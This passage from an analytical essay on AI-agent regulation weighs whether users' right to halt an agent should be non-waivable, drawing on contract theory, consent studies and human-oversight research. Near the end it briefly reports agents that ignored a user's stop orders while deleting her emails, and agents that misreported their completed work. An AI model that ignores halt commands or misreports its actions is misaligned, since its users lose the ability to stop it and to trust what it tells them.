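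Suppose the provider sues Joan for a $5,000 exit fee because she stopped the agent in April. On Shiffrin's view, a judge who refuses to help the provider collect the fee need not be acting paternalistically toward Joan.

A statute that forbids the waiver outright is harder to defend this way. If it only tells judges not to award damages for breaking such promises, they still stay out of the matter. But Shiffrin's reason applies only when the contract is objectionable enough to tarnish a court that enforces it. A $5,000 fee might be that objectionable, whereas holding an informed user to a fair price of $40 or $64 does not seem shameful. A statute that voids every waiver covers the fair ones too. Spector thinks the problem is more general, because free and informed consent usually removes the unfairness that the judge does not want to support.

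Refusing to enforce the waiver also doesn't stop a provider from switching off Joan's stop button for twelve months, because the provider doesn't need a court to do that. Lawmakers who want her to keep the power have to order the provider to supply a working button. Spector points out that Shiffrin's reasoning doesn't cover a judge who rewrites an unfair contract, because rewriting goes beyond refusing to help. A law that requires a stop button goes even further than rewriting, so Shiffrin's reasoning doesn't cover it either.

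A law that makes waivers unenforceable isn't necessarily paternalistic. Under Shiffrin's definition, lawmakers could pass it without being paternalistic if their aim was to stop providers from exploiting people or to protect outsiders. But they would need evidence of exploitation or harm to outsiders. They couldn't justify the law by saying they only want to stay out of the agreement, as a judge who refuses to enforce a waiver might.

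### Terms that almost nobody opens

A soft paternalist needs to know whether people understand what they sign. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested the common argument that standard terms don't need regulating because a minority of careful buyers will keep sellers honest for everyone else. They tracked how 48,154 monthly visitors browsed the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. At that rate, between 1,000 and 2,000 of every million people who signed up for Joan's agent would open the terms.

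Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested what people will accept without noticing. They asked 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The terms of service would have taken about a quarter of an hour to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half spent 14 seconds or less. Of the students, 93 per cent agreed to the terms, which included clauses taking the user's first-born child as payment and sharing data with the US National Security Agency. About 98 per cent missed these clauses.

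Students might be unusually careless, so in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022) Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4 per cent accepted. They spent an average of 81 seconds on the terms.

Users are little more likely to notice a reward in a licence than a threat. The software company PC Pitstop offered a reward in its licence to anyone who read that far and got in touch. *The No-Reading Problem* (2014) reports that four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000.

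The absurd clauses exaggerate the danger somewhat. NameDrop didn't exist, its "users" were taking a survey, and anyone who noticed the kidney clause could assume that no court would enforce it. But the shoppers in the browsing study were choosing real software, and they read even less.

So a click is very poor evidence that someone chose a particular term. If the only sign that Joan agreed not to interrupt her agent is a ticked box above forty pages of text, a soft paternalist has good grounds to disregard the promise, and a believer in freedom of contract should have doubts too, because Joan hardly chose the term.

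But the studies don't show how many people would refuse the promise if somebody explained it to them. It is sensible to ignore forty pages of terms one can't change, and a person who does so may still be glad to make the promise if it saves her $120. None of the experiments offered a discount for accepting the unwelcome clause. If a provider advertised a "$20 uninterrupted plan", every customer would know that she was promising something, though she might still miss the exit fee or not realise that "interrupt" included dismissing the agent. The evidence therefore counts heavily against buried waivers, but much less against waivers displayed next to the price.

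### Agreeing to what an agent will do

Recent research on AI agents involves decisions more like Joan's. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

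The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, even though they could easily have settled those decisions in advance. This is some evidence that ordinary users like to decide case by case and would be reluctant to promise a year without interruptions. But nobody offered them $10 a month to choose otherwise, and the money in the simulation wasn't theirs.

They then made little use of the choice they had kept. In that group, 148 of the overreaching actions went ahead, roughly 60 per cent of the total, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Their rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. An opponent of paternalism could fairly ask why the law should make people keep a power they use like this.

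Fatigue may be part of the answer. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to AI assistants. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If Joan has approved 200 grocery orders in a row, her provider shouldn't infer that she would happily give up the right to refuse the next one. Her choices also depend on what the product offers. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

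Even a careful reader may struggle to foresee what a waiver covers, which is rarely a problem with software licences. One instruction to an agent can set off a long series of smaller tasks, and when some fail, the agent may try another service that sees different data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a single act of consent at the start is poorly suited to this, and that withdrawing consent halfway through may not reach everything the agent has started. Joan can understand every word of her promise in January and still have little idea what she has agreed not to interrupt. It is debatable how voluntary that makes her promise, since people often knowingly accept vague risks, for instance when they marry or buy an old house.

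Joan might be bound by a waiver without clicking anything. Agents commit their users to the terms of the services they call, and *Anumati* (2026) notes that the American model statute on electronic contracts binds the user even if she doesn't know about those terms. Joan's agent might hire a travel-booking agent whose terms include a promise not to interrupt it. Respect for adult choices is a weak reason to enforce that promise, because Joan chose only to book a holiday.

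Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, expect people to have AI agents read terms for them as well, however short the terms become. That could restore some real consent. Joan could tell a reading agent never to accept a plan that stops her from dismissing her other agents, and it would check all forty pages. The reading agent would be much less useful if it came from the plan's provider, and Pasquale and Carter warn that companies may promote agents that favour the companies' own terms.

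They also worry about customers who trade large concessions for small discounts, such as a bank customer who lets an app track everything she does on her phone for a one-off reward. The bank keeps nearly all the profit, they argue, and would do so even if the customer fully understood the deal. They suggest that some forms of control over personal data should perhaps be inalienable.

### People who want to tie their own hands

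The user with the savings plan is the hardest case for a ban, because there is good evidence that people like her exist and can benefit from binding themselves.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer an account that customers could not draw on until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The bank gave customers no financial reward for accepting the restriction. Of the 710 customers randomly selected to receive the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in a control group, even though most of those offered it had declined.

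*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher arrangement, in which smokers in the Philippines could put money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the account accepted it. Those offered it, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. The effect is small across the whole group, but large given how few smokers accepted the offer.

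Missouri keeps a list of gamblers who have asked to be banned from its casinos. According to Reason's *Light Bondage* (2006), they face penalties if they gamble and give up any right to their winnings, so casinos are supposed to check the list before paying a large jackpot. Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people on the list for *One Decade of Self Exclusion*. Most had cut down their gambling, but half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after enrolling had succeeded, and the benefit seemed to come more from signing up than from enforcement. The study had no control group, and people who sign up may already be ready to stop. In Britain, more than half a million people have registered with GAMSTOP, which blocks them from licensed gambling websites.

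A psychiatric advance directive lets a patient with a serious mental illness say, while she is well, how she wants doctors to treat her in a crisis. In a trial by Swanson and colleagues, *Facilitated Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2006), 61 per cent of patients completed a directive when someone helped them, compared with 3 per cent of those who only received information. De Jong and colleagues (2016) pooled four trials of such advance statements and found that the statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23 per cent.

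Most of those statements didn't bind the patient against a later refusal, so the trials can't show that binding helped. A "self-binding" directive does bind her, by asking doctors to treat her even if she objects during an episode. Demand for it seems high among people with bipolar disorder. Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments from 565 of them in Britain and found that 82 per cent endorsed the idea. Many saw it as a way to keep control of their lives.

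People who are right that they need to bind themselves can also misjudge how strong the commitment must be. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports another experiment in the Philippines, in which savers promised regular deposits and set their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Many had apparently chosen one too small to change their behaviour, so they ended up with a fine and no savings plan.

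### What an agent that refuses would add

These tools are narrow, and each has a way out or an end date.

| Tool | What the person gives up | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | Access to the money she put into that account | On her chosen date or at her target, or earlier with proof of an emergency such as a hospital bill |
| Smoking deposit | The deposit, if she fails the test | After six months |
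| GAMSTOP | Licensed gambling websites in Britain | After six months, one year or five years, as she chose, and not before |
| Self-binding psychiatric directive in Washington State | The power to revoke her earlier instructions during a crisis | When she regains capacity; advance consent to a hospital stay covers at most 14 days |
| Joan's promise | Any interruption of the agent's bills, shopping and savings | After twelve months, and not before |

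It also matters who enforces the promise. The smokers' money went to a charity, so the bank had nothing to gain if they failed. In Washington, a patient's earlier wishes prevail over her present ones only after a clinical finding of incapacity. Joan's provider would both judge and enforce her promise, and might earn commissions on the transactions she couldn't stop.

An agent could still do things that a locked account can't. It could refuse to buy a user clothes after midnight but pay for her taxi home, hold her angry email to her sister until morning, or apply one budget across six shops. She could describe her weakness in a sentence and get a rule that fits it, whereas a bank offers everybody the same account. No trial has yet measured whether such rules work as well as the older tools.

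Much of this doesn't require Joan to waive a control power. When the agent holds back an email or declines to take $500 out of her savings, it is refusing to act, whereas halting and countermanding mainly stop it from acting. Lawmakers could protect her right to cancel anything the agent is about to do and still let her choose an agent that won't do everything she asks. These two goals conflict when the plan consists of actions, as when a user wants $200 moved into savings every Friday whatever she says that evening.

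The agent would restrain her less effectively than the casino list or the locked account. If she still has her own passwords, she can ignore its refusal, open the bank's app and move the money back herself. To prevent that, she would have to give the provider the only way into her accounts, and then she couldn't stop a fraud. A bank that locks one account protects her just as well against overspending on Friday evening without that risk, and she can use that lock even if the law voids every waiver of her power over the agent.

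## What would a non-waivable right cost, and who would pay?

A law against Joan's twelve-month promise would stop her from selling her power to halt an agent, which she might value less than the provider does. How much she would lose depends on what that power is worth to her. A simple example about an old sofa shows how to work that out.

### What the power to halt is worth

Suppose Joan's agent is selling her sofa. Using invented figures, say there is a 95 per cent chance that letting the agent finish leaves her $40 better off, and a 5 per cent chance that it takes payment from several buyers and that refunds and fees leave her $600 worse off.

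If she can't stop the agent, the sale is worth 0.95 × $40 − 0.05 × $600, or $8 on average. If she can stop it and always spots trouble in time, she loses nothing in the bad cases, so the sale is worth 0.95 × $40, or $38. The power to halt is therefore worth $30 to her.

Economists call this an option value. If V is the value to Joan of letting the agent act, and E means the average over everything that might happen, the power is worth:

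E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

The first term is her expected gain if she decides after seeing how the sale is going, because she can then replace any loss with zero. The second is her expected gain if she has to decide beforehand whether to use the agent at all. Her option not to use the agent limits what the power can be worth. If the bad case cost her $1,000, a sale she couldn't stop would lose her $12 on average, so she would sell the sofa herself. The power would prevent $50 of expected losses but be worth only $38 to her, because she could have avoided those losses anyway by not using the agent.

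The power is worth only $15 if Joan notices half of the bad cases. If she also halts one in ten of the sales that were going well, she loses another $3.80. At four in ten, the power would do her slightly more harm than good. The $30 is therefore an upper limit, and the participants in Yan's experiment, who let most of their agent's overreaching actions through, would have gained much less.

Honouring halts also costs the provider money. It may have to hold the buyers' payments for a day and employ people to sort out abandoned sales. Suppose this costs $20 a sale, even if Joan never halts one, and suppose she would notice every bad case. She won't give up the power for less than $30 and the provider won't pay more than $20, so they wouldn't make a deal even if the law allowed it. A ban on such deals would affect only users who misjudged the risk. Someone who thought the chance of disaster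 was 1 in 100 would value the power at $6 and might sell it for $15.

If honouring halts costs the provider $40, waiving the right for a $35 discount would leave Joan and the provider each $5 better off. If the cost were $50, they would have a gain of $20 to share. A ban on waivers would deprive them of that gain, and Joan could resent it even if she had understood the waiver and considered it carefully.

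### When the waiver hurts somebody else

In the bad case, the disappointed buyers may also lose $500 on hired vans and days off work, which nobody repays. The power to halt the sale in time saves them $25 on average, bringing its total value to $55. Joan and the provider have no reason to count that $25 when they bargain.

| Provider's cost of honouring halts | Joan and the provider together, if she waives | The buyers | Everyone together |
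|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Lose $10, so they don't agree to it | Lose $25 | Lose $35 |
| $40 | Gain $10 | Lose $25 | Lose $15 |
| $50 | Gain $20 | Lose $25 | Lose $5 |
| $60 | Gain $30 | Lose $25 | Gain $5 |

If preserving the power costs the provider $40 or $50, the waiver benefits the people who sign it only because the buyers bear the losses. If it costs more than $55, the waiver does more good than harm overall, though the buyers still lose. If Joan notices only half of the bad cases, the power is worth $27.50 to everyone together, so a waiver that saves the provider $40 is worth making even after counting the buyers' losses.

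Explaining the risk to Joan more clearly would not help the buyers. Zamir and Ayres (2020), in *A Theory of Mandatory Rules*, make this point about disclosure duties and other rules meant to improve how people make contracts. Better information helps the parties protect themselves, but they may still agree to something that harms others. Bond and Newman (2006), in *Prohibitions on Punishments in Private Contracts*, explore whether harm to outsiders could explain why a borrower can't agree to go to prison if she defaults, even if she and the lender would both accept the clause.

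These sums hold only if the agent sells the sofa either way. If honouring halts cost $40 and the law forbade waivers, a sale worth $38 to Joan would not cover its costs, and the provider might stop offering furniture sales. Joan and the provider would then lose the $8 that a sale that could not be halted was worth to them. The buyers would be safe, and Joan, the provider and the buyers would together be better off than with either kind of sale. But the law could get the same result by making Joan or the provider compensate the buyers, if the buyers took the trouble to claim.

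### Why the provider may not pay

A provider that has to honour halts will try to recover the cost from its users. The law professor Richard Craswell, in *Promises and prices*, describes this as economists' standard prediction when contract law becomes more expensive for sellers. He allows two exceptions. Sellers can't raise prices if the buyers who are only just willing to buy put no value on the new right and the sellers can't leave the market or sell less, and they needn't raise them if they can avoid the cost for nothing. Neither exception fits AI agents well, because a provider can close a service and a working stop button costs money to build and maintain.

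How much of the cost reaches users depends on the market. A report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading found that the share passed on depends on whether a cost falls on one firm or the whole industry, and on how strongly firms compete. A mandatory right to halt would affect every provider, so none could keep its price down by avoiding the cost. According to the textbook figures given by the consultancy Oxera, a monopolist passes on about 50 per cent of a cost increase, and firms in a market with a few large competitors pass on between 50 and 100 per cent. Lawmakers can't change this by declaring that the provider must pay. Who hands over a tax doesn't determine who bears it, a principle that *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extends to imperfect competition.

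But users can gain even when the price rises. Craswell points out that judges sometimes overlook what buyers get for the extra money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the right to halt costs providers $4 a month per user and is worth $6 a month to each user. If providers compete hard, the price rises by $4 and each user gains $2. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve would raise its price by half the cost plus half the value, or $5. That is more than the right costs to supply, but users still gain $1. If the right were worth only $2 to them, the monopolist would raise its price by $3 and they would lose $1. Users do worse with the smaller increase, so rising subscription prices would be little help in judging whether the law was a mistake.

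### What happened when childbirth had to be insured

Economists have studied the same question for benefits that employers must provide. In 1989 Lawrence Summers argued that compulsory benefits can be more efficient than tax-funded ones. Gruber (1994), in *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, explains the reasoning that if workers value a benefit at what it costs, they will accept wages lower by that amount. They are then no worse off, and the employer has no reason to hire fewer of them.

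Gruber tested this on insurance for childbirth. In the early 1970s many American health plans excluded it or paid only a small fixed sum. Between 1975 and 1979, 23 states passed laws against treating pregnancy differently from comparable illnesses, and a federal law of October 1978 applied the rule nationally. Gruber estimated that adding full cover for childbirth cost about $360 a year for a woman in her twenties with family insurance, or 4.6 per cent of her earnings.

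He compared the wages of married women aged 20 to 40 in Illinois, New Jersey and New York, before and after those states passed their laws, with those of similar women in five states without such a law. Wages in the three states might have fallen for some other reason, so he also subtracted the relative change among people the laws didn't directly affect, namely everyone over 40 and single men aged 20 to 40. On this measure the women's wages fell by 5.4 per cent. After he allowed for education, industry and other differences, the fall was 4.3 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

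Gruber then estimated the laws' cost per worker and the share of it that had come out of wages. His estimates of that share ranged from 109 to 214 per cent for the state laws and from 59 to 90 per cent for the federal law. None of these estimates is precise, but he concluded from them together that women of childbearing age and their husbands had paid roughly the whole cost. The married women's total work barely changed, as one would expect if they valued the cover. Single women in the three states did worse, because their wages fell by about as much and they also worked about 6 per cent less.

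If a right to halt followed this pattern, users would pay for it through their subscriptions and providers would lose few customers. The law would then do little harm to the market, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted providers to bear the cost. Gruber observes that if a compulsory benefit is meant to help a deprived group, lawmakers may not have intended that group to pay the whole cost through lower wages.

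### Users who never press stop

An employer could see which workers might need maternity cover, but a provider can't tell at sign-up who will keep interrupting an agent. Gruber was unsure whether his results would extend to differences that employers can't easily observe. *Contract Law* (Craswell 1998), an encyclopedia entry, describes two possible outcomes in such a market. If sellers can't tell buyers apart, they may charge everyone the same price. If buyers' choices reveal who needs more protection, those buyers may get it and pay more, while the others pay less. Joan's $20 and $30 plans sort users by their choices in this way, and a ban on the $20 plan would push users towards a single price.

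Suppose two users in ten interrupt their agents constantly, each costing the provider $20 a month, and the other eight never do. If the provider spreads the cost evenly over all ten, each user pays $4 a month. The eight who never interrupt each pay $48 a year, and the two who do each pay $192 a year less than if they covered their own costs.

Not all of that $48 is a subsidy. A user who would halt a bad sale gets protection for her money even in a year when nothing goes wrong, just as a homeowner benefits from fire insurance even if her house never burns down. If that protection is worth $30 on a sale as risky as the sofa, she gets $60 of value from two such sales a year. Users who never check on their agents, and so would never stop them, pay $48 and get nothing in return.

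It is hard to guess which group is richer. The constant interrupters might be enthusiasts with several accounts and a lot of money at stake, in which case busy people on ordinary incomes would be paying for them. Or they might be people who watch every payment because they are close to their overdraft limit. Craswell's *Passing on the Costs of Legal Rules* (1991) analyses what determines how such rules divide gains and losses. Zamir and Ayres cite it when warning that a mandatory rule can take from the poor. They accept that taxes and benefits are generally a better way to redistribute money.

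Even if waivers were banned, a provider could charge users different prices by giving a monthly rebate to those who hadn't interrupted their agents. The rebate would reduce the subsidy, but Joan would lose money by halting her agent, so she might hesitate when she was only half sure that something was wrong. If lawmakers also banned the rebate to remove that reason to hesitate, quiet users would bear the full $48.

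Uniform prices would also give providers a reason to avoid expensive customers. Summers warned that compulsory benefits can "work against the interests of those who most require the benefit being offered", since a firm that can't pay some workers less may not hire them. A provider that can't charge a frequent interrupter more might likewise turn her away because of how she used her last agent, leaving her with no agent to use her right on.

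### Deals that depend on staying the course

Whether Joan can withdraw also matters to shops, tradesmen and other agents. Halting an agent doesn't cancel a contract it has already made, but many dealings require the other side to spend money before anyone is bound, or to trust that a series of steps will continue.

Suppose Joan's agent asks a joiner for a made-to-measure table. The table costs him $800 to make, including $300 of timber that he must cut before she is committed, and he wants a $100 profit. He would charge $900 if he were sure the buyer would go through with the order. If one customer in ten stops their agent after he has cut the timber, and he can't recover the loss, he has to charge about $944 to make the same average profit per order. If half of them stop, he has to charge $1,300, and he will probably refuse to deal with agents. Joan may be very reliable, but she pays the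 higher price too if the law prevents her from proving it by giving up her right to stop the agent.

Joan can solve much of this without giving up the power to halt. A deposit of $400, which the joiner keeps if she withdraws, covers his timber and his profit and brings the price back to $900. As under the ordinary agency rule, she can still stop if she pays. The deposit would fail if lawmakers wrote the right so broadly that Joan owed nobody anything after a halt. A non-waivable right against the provider harms her dealings with others much less than a right to walk away from everyone for free. But fixed payments don't suit every deal. Zamir and Ayres note that a promise to pay high damages can show that a person is able and willing to perform, and that striking out such promises will sometimes hurt both sides even if the rule is sensible overall.

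A deposit also can't replace an agent that is known to be stubborn. Joan might want hers to tell a dealer that it will never pay more than $800 for a washing machine. A dealer who knows that she can't intervene before the sale closes has to accept $800 or lose the sale, but if he knows that she can always override the agent, he can wait for her to give in and pay more. Being unable to waive the override therefore costs her money. Most of what she loses goes to the dealer, though, so this is a weaker objection to a non-waivable right for a lawmaker who cares about both of them.

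Losing the ability to make binding commitments would probably do the most harm in contracts between businesses, which make larger deals and have lawyers to read them. Schwartz and Sepe (2026), in *Deregulating Contracts*, argue that the law already prevents sophisticated firms from contracting efficiently because it regulates the procedural terms of their contracts, and that legislators should repeal those restrictions or turn them into defaults. Their argument is not quite about clauses that determine who may stop an AI agent, but a hotel chain and a booking company that want their agents to trade rooms all night without interference would make the same complaint about a ban on waivers. If both companies could afford the losses, it is hard to see whom the ban would protect.

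### Halting at a convenient moment

The option-value formula counts every loss that Joan avoids as a gain. This is correct only if the loss disappears, as it does when nobody sells the same sofa twice, rather than moving to somebody else.

Suppose a user's agent agrees to buy euros at today's rate, with payment at five o'clock. By then the euros are equally likely to be worth $100 more or $100 less than the agreed price, so on average she gains nothing from the deal. If she can halt the payment and escape the deal, she will do so whenever the euros have fallen. That saves her $100 half the time, so her power to halt is worth $50 on average. The currency dealer loses the same $50. He will charge for it if he can, or stop accepting orders from agents whose users can withdraw.

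Users could exploit a provider in the same way. If the provider earns its commission only when the agent books a holiday, Joan could let the agent compare flights and hotels for three hours, halt it just before it pays, and book everything herself. Someone bidding at an online auction could use an agent to scare off rivals, then halt the agent before its bid became binding.

A provider might therefore want a waiver that it hardly ever uses. Zamir and Ayres discuss the general argument that firms with reputations to protect treat reasonable customers well whatever the contract says, and rely on harsh terms only against people who abuse their goodwill. They find it important but incomplete. Reputation protects occasional customers less than large, regular ones, because their goodwill is worth less, and some firms will enforce the harsh term against somebody who didn't deserve it. Joan would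 be relying on the provider to distinguish a user who halted her agent in a panic from one who was dodging the provider's commission. A narrower clause, which charged for the three hours of work if she made the same booking within a week, would deal with the abuse without restricting her power to halt the agent.

### When offering the waiver is a signal

Gruber's findings raise the question of why employers didn't offer maternity cover before the law required it, since they could have paid lower wages in return if women valued the cover at what it cost. Gruber suggests that the market may have failed because insurance attracts the people most likely to claim. Aghion and Hermalin (1990), in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*, analyse a related failure and argue that forbidding a term can help even people who would have agreed to it.

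In the paper's main example, an entrepreneur knows whether her project is good or bad, but the investor doesn't. She can show that it is good by promising him a large payment if it fails, perhaps including her house. The promise costs less, on average, for someone with a good project because she is less likely to have to pay. Once entrepreneurs with good projects make this promise, investors assume that anyone who doesn't has a bad one. An entrepreneur with a good project may then risk her house even though she would rather be treated as average and keep it safe. If the law forbids the promise, investors can't infer anything from its absence, and both types of entrepreneur can end up better off.

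Promises not to interrupt an agent could work the same way. Suppose half of all users are calm and half are restless. A calm user costs her provider $20 a year in complaints and support, and a restless one costs $80, whether or not they have promised not to interrupt. Providers can't tell the two apart, so competition leads them to charge everyone the average, $50. Each month without the power to halt the agent costs a calm user $3 in lost safety and a restless user $5, because she worries more.

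A calm user can now offer to give up the power for one month in return for $4 off. No restless user would do that, so the provider can safely agree. Users who don't make the offer then look more likely to be restless, so their price goes up. Some restless users start copying the calm ones, who have to promise more months to stand out. The promises stop growing at twelve months, when a restless user would give up safety worth $60, as much as she could save by passing for calm. Calm users then pay $20 and give up safety worth $36, a total of $56, while restless users pay $80. If the law forbade the promise, both would pay $50. A calm user couldn't get that price by refusing to promise on her own, because the provider would take her for restless and charge her $80.

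A default rule wouldn't stop this race. Aghion and Hermalin stress that the protection must be non-waivable, since people would otherwise waive it to look good, and its benefits would disappear.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the promise cost calm users only $1 a month, their total cost would be $32 with it and $50 without it, so the ban would only make them subsidise restless users. If four users in five were restless, the single price would be $68, and calm users would again prefer to make the promise. Aghion and Hermalin likewise find that a restriction is most likely to help when good and bad types don't differ too much.

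The argument also depends on who proposes the terms. In their main model the person with the private information does, and they show that a restriction can't improve efficiency if the uninformed side has the bargaining power and makes the offers. A dominant provider that writes its own plans and knows little about its users fits that description, so Joan can't use this argument against it. If several uninformed providers compete for users, a ban may help, but possibly only if the law also requires people to buy, as a compulsory pension scheme does. Nobody proposes to make people buy AI agents, and calm users who disliked the single price could go without one. The argument fits better where the user makes the offer, as when a small firm seeking credit tells its suppliers that it can't stop its agent's payments.

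Even without asking for promises, a provider can also learn within a few months how often each user interrupts her agent, and set her price accordingly. Aghion and Hermalin assume that a contract can't depend on hidden facts like this one, which is reasonable for a new customer but less so for an old one. They add that protected people may take less care, so users who can always halt their agents might do so on a whim. They also leave open the possibility that banning one signal leads people to use a worse one. Users who rarely interrupt their agents, if they could no longer promise not to, might offer the provider three years of bank statements instead.

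## Would a right to stop an agent protect users and others in practice?

Even if a legislature makes halting an AI agent a right that users cannot waive, Joan still has to notice that something is wrong, find the control and stop the agent before her $4,000 is gone. She may also have to prove afterwards that she did so.

### Noticing a mistake

People are often poor supervisors of automated systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee governments' algorithms. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people couldn't reliably catch the errors and biases the policies relied on them to catch. He also thought the policies created a false sense of security and made it easier for vendors and policymakers to escape blame.

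Green was writing about government algorithms, before AI agents were in wide use. Joan has her own money at stake and might pay more attention than an official would, but people who supervise AI agents have had similar trouble. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks missed. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

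Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but often used a check that could not have exposed the mistake, such as running the supplied example again. In five cases, a participant produced a result that revealed the mistake but didn't recognise it.

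Visible failures were much easier to catch, and they seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, Joan will watch her agent closely the day after it orders eleven washing machines, but less closely after a week of correct grocery orders. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their first results, though some of that improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

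A better record of an agent's work does not necessarily make users better at judging whether the agent is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A right to audit could therefore give Joan a clearer log but also make her more confident in wrong results.

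The value of a stop button also depends on the type of failure. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks, and found 6,623 failures. The most common kind, at 15 per cent, was an agent that kept running without making progress. One user's agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A user can see this happening and stop it. In another 10 per cent, the agent misreported what it had done, which a user may not discover until the agent has finished. These figures are shares of complaints, so they can't show how often agents fail. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users to rate different failures, the ones they considered most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

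Supervising an agent gives users some protection. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, although they noticed fewer of the tricks than when they worked alone. Users can also do much of their supervising before anything goes wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Of these steps, the power to halt the agent is mainly useful while they watch it run.

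Joan will probably watch the agent less over time. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving its steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. That may be sensible if they have learned which tasks it does well, but it also means that a right to halt protects a typical user mostly against failures obvious enough for her to notice.

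### Finding the stop button

Summer Yue noticed almost immediately that her agent was deleting emails, but it ignored her typed orders to stop. A screenshot that the programmer Willison (2026) described shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop. She had no other way to stop it from her phone. She had told it beforehand to wait for her approval, but it lost that instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space.

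Yue could at least get to the computer her agent was running on. If Joan rents her agent, it runs on the provider's machines, and she has only the controls the provider gives her. Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their survey gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

Even a visible stop button may depend on several companies to work. When an agent works inside the messaging service Slack, the button only sends a notice to the agent's maker, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* page. The maker's software should then stop the work, clean up and tell the user it has stopped. If the maker hasn't set up its software to receive the notice, the user sees a loading symbol that she can't click. In a workplace, the user may have no switch at all. Advice on the website of ServiceNow, which sells software for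 running office processes, leaves disabling an agent to administrators, and one of the switches it describes only prevents new runs from starting.

A provider may also deliberately make the control hard to find, as some companies do with cancelling subscriptions. Amazon Prime customers had the right to cancel, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to do so, while joining took only a click or two. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The company agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

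American law on cancelling is patchy, so how easily people can cancel depends partly on where they live. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 covers online "negative option" sales, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to be charged (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). Sellers must offer a simple way to stop the charges, but the Act doesn't define "simple". In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. New York City has since adopted its own rules (Bode, 2026, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*), and there are similar efforts in other cities and states (Williams,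 2026, *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*).

Rules that make subscriptions easy to cancel were not written to halt AI agents. A user could cancel in one click and still have an agent with her passwords until the end of the month she had paid for. But the FTC's idea that cancelling should be as easy as signing up applies well to agents. If a user can start an agent by typing a sentence on her phone, a provider that makes her call an office during business hours to halt it has taken away most of her right to stop it.

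### Stopping it in time

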